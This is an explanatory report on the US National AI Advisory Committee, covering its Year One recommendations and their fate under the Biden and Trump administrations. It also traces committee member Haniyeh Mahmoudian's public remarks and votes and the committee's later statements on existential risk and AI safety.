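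Haven and colleagues also wanted Congress to act, beginning with a comprehensive privacy law. NAIAC had directed most of its recommendations at the President and the agencies, which have limited power over private companies without new legislation. The four members called for public-interest audits in which affected people take part, and for protection for workers whose employers use algorithms to hire, monitor and fire them. They also wanted much more public debate, because members held different views on AI governance and the public "deserves to see those differences articulated". Consensus reports do not show such differences well, and the four members' statement is one of the few places where a reader can see the committee disagree.

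The critics' most specific complaint was the lack of attention to criminal justice. The chair and vice chair acknowledged the gap in their opening letter and said the separate Law Enforcement Subcommittee would deal with the subject. Its remit included facial recognition, bias, data security and civil liberties. This division of labour was reasonable but slow. The chair had approved the subcommittee in May 2022, and it had no members until April 2023. When NIST announced the report in June, it also listed nine new areas of focus for the committee, including "Rights-Respecting AI" and AI in the workplace, so the critics got at least part of what they asked for.

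### What the industry members emphasised

Victoria Espinel, who led the trustworthy AI group and ran a software trade association, wrote that the success of AI products would depend on public trust. She praised the AI RMF and wanted both government and business to adopt it. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote, "You can't manage what you can't measure," and argued that better measurements of AI would lead to better policy. Sayan Chakraborty of Workday asked for rules that would build trust without holding back innovation.

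These members treated trust mostly as a product of good tools and practices, while the four critics wanted enforceable limits on companies. But members' employers didn't perfectly predict their opinions. O'Sullivan, one of the four, ran an AI risk company herself. Christina Montgomery of IBM supported regulation based on risk, but she also thought companies sometimes had to ask whether they should build a technology at all. Paula Goldman of Salesforce worried that generative AI was moving much faster than democratic decision-making, and Susan Gonzales wrote about including underrepresented communities. Mahmoudian's job at a software company is therefore not enough to place her in either camp.

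### The executive order of October 2023

A NIST spokesperson, quoted in Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right*, said it was up to the President and NAIIO to decide how to apply the recommendations.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about five months after the date on the report. Section 10 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance requiring every agency to designate a Chief AI Officer. OMB issued the guidance in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. The order also required minimum safeguards wherever the government's use of AI affected people's rights or safety. These included checking for discrimination, telling people about the use of AI and giving them a way to challenge a bad decision. The order drew these practices from both the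 AI RMF and the Blueprint, which brought it somewhat closer to the four critics' position than the committee's plan was.

Biden's order departed from some of NAIAC's recommendations. Instead of a trial in three agencies, it set requirements for the whole government. It created an interagency council under OMB for agencies' own use of AI and a White House AI Council for wider policy, but the Vice President chaired neither. The order could not appropriate money, so the proposals for the Justice Department, NIST and the research institute still depended on Congress.

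The policy on Chief AI Officers closely resembles the report's recommendation, including the sequence of an executive order followed by an OMB memorandum. White House staff quite possibly took the idea from NAIAC, but there are other good explanations. Congress had already required OMB guidance on agencies' use of AI in a 2020 law, and NAIAC itself had complained that the guidance was overdue. Some agencies already had a senior official for AI. The order's passage on Chief AI Officers refers to two earlier executive orders and does not mention the committee. NAIAC's later list of its own successes is not enough to show that the report caused the change; we would need drafts or testimony from the people who wrote the order.

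It is even harder to credit the committee with progress on its international proposals. Governments have held a series of AI summits since November 2023, including in Seoul and New Delhi, which fits NAIAC's suggestion well, but Britain started the series. The proposed research institute and climate coalition do not appear to exist.

### What survived the change of president

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office with *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025). Three days later he signed another order requiring officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation did not automatically cancel those actions, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* pointed out. OMB's rules on Chief AI Officers therefore stayed in place until OMB replaced them.

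*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) rescinded M-24-10 on 3 April 2025 but kept much of its structure. Agencies must still have a Chief AI Officer and publish an annual inventory of AI uses, and OMB still runs an interagency council. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must follow minimum risk practices and stop using a system if they can't reduce its risks adequately. The larger agencies also had 180 days to write a public AI strategy, which NAIAC had recommended for every agency.

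The purpose of the job has since changed. NAIAC wanted an official who would first ask whether the agency should use AI at all, whereas Vought wanted one to "champion" the agency's AI goals and told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to adoption. Lynne Parker, who had briefed NAIAC's first meeting as director of NAIIO, was by then a senior White House science official. In a statement from the White House (2025), she welcomed the new memoranda for removing "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". The position the committee recommended has lasted under two presidents with very different views on AI, but an agency can fill it without adopting the committee's caution.

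NIST published the AI RMF under instructions from Congress nine months before Biden's order, so the order's revocation left the framework in place as voluntary guidance. It has less political support than in 2023. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Federal agencies must follow OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI, which overlap with the framework but do not make it binding as a whole. Anyone citing the framework in 2026 should therefore check which version they mean, and should not assume that the administration still endorses all of the text that NAIAC recommended.

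## What Mahmoudian said in public, and the committee's later positions

Most of Mahmoudian's public remarks concern how companies should build AI responsibly, which was her job at DataRobot. Web searches for her name turn up no comment on the Year One report and nothing from 2025 or 2026, though they can miss recordings and print articles. In one interview she discussed government policy at length, including several topics that overlap with the report. NAIAC later took positions on existential risk and AI safety while she was a member, but her own opinion on either is not known.

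### Talks and interviews about her company work

In 2022 Mahmoudian spoke as DataRobot's ethicist at EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference in Boston. Her main example, according to ITPro Today's *EmTech Digital Explores Data-centric AI, AI Ethics* (2022), was a healthcare company whose AI model used people's total past medical costs to estimate how sick they were. Immigrants and some racial minorities in the United States use the healthcare system less often, so their costs are lower and the model would rate them as healthier than equally ill people who see doctors more often. Mahmoudian said that asking the right questions about the model's assumptions would have revealed the problem.

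The data company Sama published *DataRobot's Global AI Ethicist Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Ph.D*, an episode of its podcast How AI Happens, on 30 March 2023, less than four weeks before NAIAC debated its draft report in public. Mahmoudian talked about bias, trust and her work with DataRobot's customers, and NAIAC appears only in her biography. She said that people sometimes take guardrails to mean sound technical practice, and argued that the idea should also cover governance and ethics. A technical guardrail might be a check that a loan model still works on new customers, while a governance guardrail might be a rule about who has to approve the model and who can switch it off.

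Miriam Vogel, the chair of NAIAC, also interviewed Mahmoudian for *In AI We Trust?*, the podcast of Vogel's nonprofit, EqualAI. In the episode "Who should be involved in AI ethics?", they discussed company culture, the questions to ask before designing a model, and the need to involve different groups. The episode notes are undated and identify Mahmoudian only as DataRobot's ethicist, so the interview may predate her appointment in April 2022, but this is a guess.

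Mahmoudian made her clearest statement about the government's role in an undated interview with the electronics magazine EE Times, which identified her by her job at DataRobot. "I would say we still need the foundation from the federal government," she said, in a passage reproduced by Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts. She said the federal government should take care of privacy, for example, because practically everyone in the country is entitled to it.

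In February 2024 DataRobot joined a consortium supporting the new US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that was to develop ways of testing AI. Mahmoudian called the consortium "a beacon of progress" in a DataRobot press release. She was speaking for her employer, but NAIAC had also backed the institute two months earlier.

### Her interview on AI policy

Mahmoudian's interview closest to NAIAC's work is with Sanjay Puri, host of the podcast Regulating AI. He introduced her in the episode, *Educating Society on Responsible Use of AI with Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, as DataRobot's ethicist and an adviser to NAIAC. The episode is undated, but it must be later than 30 October 2023 because they discussed President Biden's executive order. Puri listed the committee's recommendations among the resources they mentioned but didn't name a particular document.

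Puri's summary covers eleven topics, including partnerships between government and companies to teach people about AI and retrain workers, and the need for realistic qualifications in AI jobs. On regulation, they discussed the EU AI Act's risk categories, how the American approach differed, and the need for laws that can adapt. Among the ethical risks, Puri singled out the lack of AI literacy (a basic understanding of what AI does and how to use it). They also discussed deepfakes and democracy, and the need for companies to disclose when they use AI. Because the wording is Puri's, the summary is better evidence of what Mahmoudian talked about than of exactly what she thinks.

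### How her remarks compare with the report

| Subject | Mahmoudian's remarks | Year One report | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Qualifications for AI jobs should be realistic (Regulating AI) | Employers should hire for skills rather than degrees | Close match |
| Education | Government and companies should work together on AI education and retraining (Regulating AI) | Mostly training for civil servants | She goes further |
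| Governance | Developers need accountability at every stage (Regulating AI) | Agencies and companies should adopt the AI RMF, which runs from design to everyday use | Close match |
| Marginalised communities | They should be able to take part in AI and benefit from it (Regulating AI) | More groups should take part in AI research | Match |
| Regulation | Laws should be flexible (Regulating AI) | Mostly executive action and voluntary guidance | Partial match |
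| Disclosure | Companies need to tell users about their AI (Regulating AI) | No action requiring this of companies | She goes further |
| Privacy | The federal government should provide the foundation (Qwoted) | No recommendation for a general privacy law | She goes further |

The four members who criticised the report wanted Congress to begin with a comprehensive privacy law, and Mahmoudian's comment on privacy is broadly in line with that. But she didn't ask for a particular law, and because her comment is undated, we can't tell whether she was responding to that debate.

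Mahmoudian is not known to have commented publicly on NAIRR, the research observatory, the digital service academy or immigration, although her working groups dealt with these subjects. The lack of known remarks means little, because the published summaries of her interviews are short and she may have mentioned NAIRR or immigration when she discussed the executive order, which covered both.

### The case for education and flexible rules

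Mahmoudian isn't known to have set out a full argument for education and flexible regulation in one place, but her remarks contain most of a good one. In her healthcare example, nobody had to intend any discrimination. The company chose a number that was convenient but misleading. A rule against using race in the model would not have helped, since the bias came in through the costs. The company needed someone who knew why some patients stay away from doctors and could raise the problem before the model was built. Education produces more people like that, and realistic job requirements let companies hire them, including, say, an experienced nurse without a degree in machine learning.

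The case for risk categories is that AI that recommends films doesn't need the same rules as AI that diagnoses cancer. The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones such as hiring, and leaves most of the rest alone. Rules also need to be flexible because the technology changes while legislators are still writing them. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they agreed on it in December 2023.

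The four critics on the committee could accept all this and still object that it does too little for people harmed by an AI system. A patient who understands AI well may still have no way to find out that a model ranked them too low, or to make the company correct it. Flexible rules can also leave too much to the judgement of the company that profits from the system. Mahmoudian's support for disclosure partly answers this, because people have to know about a system before they can challenge it, but disclosure doesn't give them a way to appeal. Education works best against mistakes that nobody noticed, and much less well when a company knows about a problem and chooses not to fix it.

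NAIAC later moved toward both positions. In October 2023 it recommended that agencies applying the AI RMF ensure that AI cannot be used to violate civil rights, and define what algorithmic discrimination means in their own fields. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), which lists Mahmoudian as a member, included the four members' call for a rights-based approach among the priorities that Biden's order had taken up.

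NAIAC's *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023) called for a national campaign that would prioritize students, workers, underrepresented communities and adults likely to lose their jobs to AI. This is much broader than the training for civil servants in the Year One report, and closer to what Mahmoudian discussed with Puri. But the committee's education group worked on literacy, and the later membership list does not list her in that group.

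### Her committee work after the first report

Mahmoudian later co-chaired the AI Futures group. On 22 February 2024 the group held a public panel on AI and science, with speakers from Google, Microsoft, NASA and two universities. Mahmoudian thanked them and invited the other members to ask questions, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024). The account of the panel includes none of her opinions.

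The same minutes are a rare record of her individual votes. The committee considered its Law Enforcement Subcommittee's work plan and three recommendations on transparency. The recommendations would narrow two exceptions that let agencies leave common commercial products and sensitive law enforcement uses out of their AI inventories. They would also require federal law enforcement agencies to write policies for high-risk AI and publish most of them.

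Mahmoudian voted "approve with edits" on all four, as did most of the members present. The minutes do not attribute any of the edits to her, so her reasons are largely unclear from the votes. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself from the vote on commercial products, and Ayanna Howard recused herself from the one on sensitive uses. No reason was recorded for either recusal.

The panel contributed to NAIAC's *Harnessing AI for Scientific Progress* (2024), which paired benefits of AI, such as helping to discover drugs, with risks, such as helping someone to create biological weapons. The AI Futures group had also planned to publish findings and recommendations on AI and the economy within six months of the February meeting. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), which lists the committee's publications up to 21 January 2025, includes no separate document on that subject.

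### A two-sentence statement on existential risk

NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (October 2023) consists of two sentences. The committee wrote that arguments about existential risk should not detract from the need to address AI's existing risks or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society." It did not explain its reasoning or list its members. Mahmoudian was a member at the time, but how she voted is unknown.

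The committee later said it had issued the statement amid growing public discussion of the subject. In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors, along with other scholars and company executives, had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two signatories, Brauner and Chan (2023), responded in an article that August to the objection that such warnings distract from present harms. The first sentence of NAIAC's statement closely resembles that objection.

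The reasoning is presumably that officials have limited time and money. If the Justice Department's tiny programme on civil rights and AI turned to more distant dangers, people with discrimination complaints would wait longer. This is a reasonable worry, but NAIAC gave no evidence that concern about existential risk had displaced other work. Some measures, such as improving the government's ability to test AI systems, also help it prepare for both biased models and dangerous ones.

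Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, had already discussed both kinds of risk in a written statement for the AI Futures group's meeting on 3 August 2023. He argued that AI's enormous benefits would be possible only if people dealt with risks ranging from bias and discrimination to misuse that could threaten democracy and national security within one to three years. It is unclear whether Mahmoudian was co-chair by then.

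The committee did not deny existential risk or estimate its likelihood in its statement, so the statement does not conflict with Bengio's view. In the same month, NAIAC also published findings on future risks, including people getting around safety measures and the destabilisation of democracy. NIST classes both the statement and the Year One report as "non-decisional", so the label doesn't mean that the committee took the statement less seriously.

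### What the committee meant by AI safety

NAIAC explained its reasons much more fully in *AI Safety* (2024), published in May after two panels with 15 experts. Mahmoudian is on the member list but not among the six named contributors from the safety, trust and rights group. A quorum approved the document, but the committee published no list of votes.

Its main argument is that safety depends on where and how people use a system as well as on the model itself. A self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians with darker skin has a technical fault, but a language model can do harm while working perfectly, for example by writing a convincing phishing email. The committee pointed to the Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as accidents in which organisations and human decisions mattered as well as engineering. It therefore included bias and discrimination in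 AI safety, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

The committee also thought the research was thin. Safety made up about 2% of AI research, by a Georgetown University estimate, and the evidence for catastrophic risks was "for now, largely speculative." Of the existing evaluations of generative AI, 86% looked at what systems could do rather than at how people interacted with them or how they affected society. That figure doesn't measure the evaluations' quality, but it is good evidence for the committee's complaint that researchers were neglecting the social side.

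NAIAC recommended that the AI Safety Institute cover near-term and long-term risks, simple and advanced systems, and both technical failures and wider effects on society. It also asked for substantial federal funding for research, especially sociotechnical research, extending a proposal from the Year One report. The broad definition makes it harder to dismiss either discrimination or catastrophe as outside the institute's remit, but it doesn't help a small institute set priorities. The committee later estimated the institute's budget at about $10 million, which could not pay for serious work on everything in the list.

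### Advice to the Trump administration

MeriTalk reported that NAIAC approved a draft report for President Trump on 28 January 2025, eight days after he returned to office. Mahmoudian's scheduled term had not yet ended, but the draft (NAIAC, 2025) does not name the members, and the published accounts of the meeting do not give individual votes.

The committee again asked for a fully staffed NAIIO, a multilateral research institute, wider international use of the AI RMF, and help for small organisations. It repeated its call for a literacy campaign, which Susan Gonzales said was meant "to raise curiosity and hopefully to lower fear", according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025). It also suggested a "GI Bill" for AI skills, named after the law that paid for veterans' education, and a plan to offer workers displaced by AI help with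 food, health care and housing as well as training. Its five general priorities now included partnerships between government and companies, one of Mahmoudian's topics with Puri.

The presentation had changed the most. The committee tied its advice to Trump's first-term orders and to American competitiveness, and argued that safety standards would help the AI market by building trust. It wrongly credited Trump with signing its founding law in December 2019; Congress passed that law over his veto more than a year later. The draft still asked for a significant increase in the AI Safety Institute's budget. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

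### Whether the committee still meets

It is unclear whether NAIAC still meets in 2026. NIST updated its page on the committee in July 2026, which suggests that the committee still formally exists. Four people who joined in September 2024, including the former federal personnel chief Beth Cobert, have terms that run until September 2027, according to NAIAC. But neither the page nor the terms show that the members have met. The White House announced an AI task force in October 2026, but its relationship to NAIAC is unclear.
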